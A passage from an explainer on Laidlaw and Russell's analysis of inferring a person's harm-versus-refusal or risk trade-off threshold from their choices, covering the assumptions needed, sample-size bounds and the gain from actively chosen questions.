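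In reward learning, a similar threshold would appear when annotators choose between answering and refusing a request that might be harmful. Clear cases would show that they dislike both harm and unnecessary refusals, but only uncertain cases would show how they weigh one against the other.

The guarantee requires that the analyst know the probability $q$ in each case and that the person minimise expected loss using the same probabilities. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that the distribution of cases is rarely known in practice and that people may not follow expected utility theory. The person's choices must also be consistent, because the error would shrink more slowly if choices near the threshold were partly random, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

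The theory allows some systematic mistakes. If the doctor considers only blood pressure and heart rate, and the analyst knows this, the same formula holds with probabilities based on those two measurements. If the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor ignores, the result also requires a smoothness condition, and the number of decisions that is sufficient grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

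A designer who could choose the cases would need far fewer decisions. With a perfectly consistent person, the designer could ask about a 50% risk, then 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and so on, and would locate $c$ to within 0.05 after four questions, instead of the 74 decisions needed when only observing. But Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may choose differently when someone describes a risk to them than when they learn about it from experience, so answers to hypothetical questions may not reveal the trade-off they make in real decisions.
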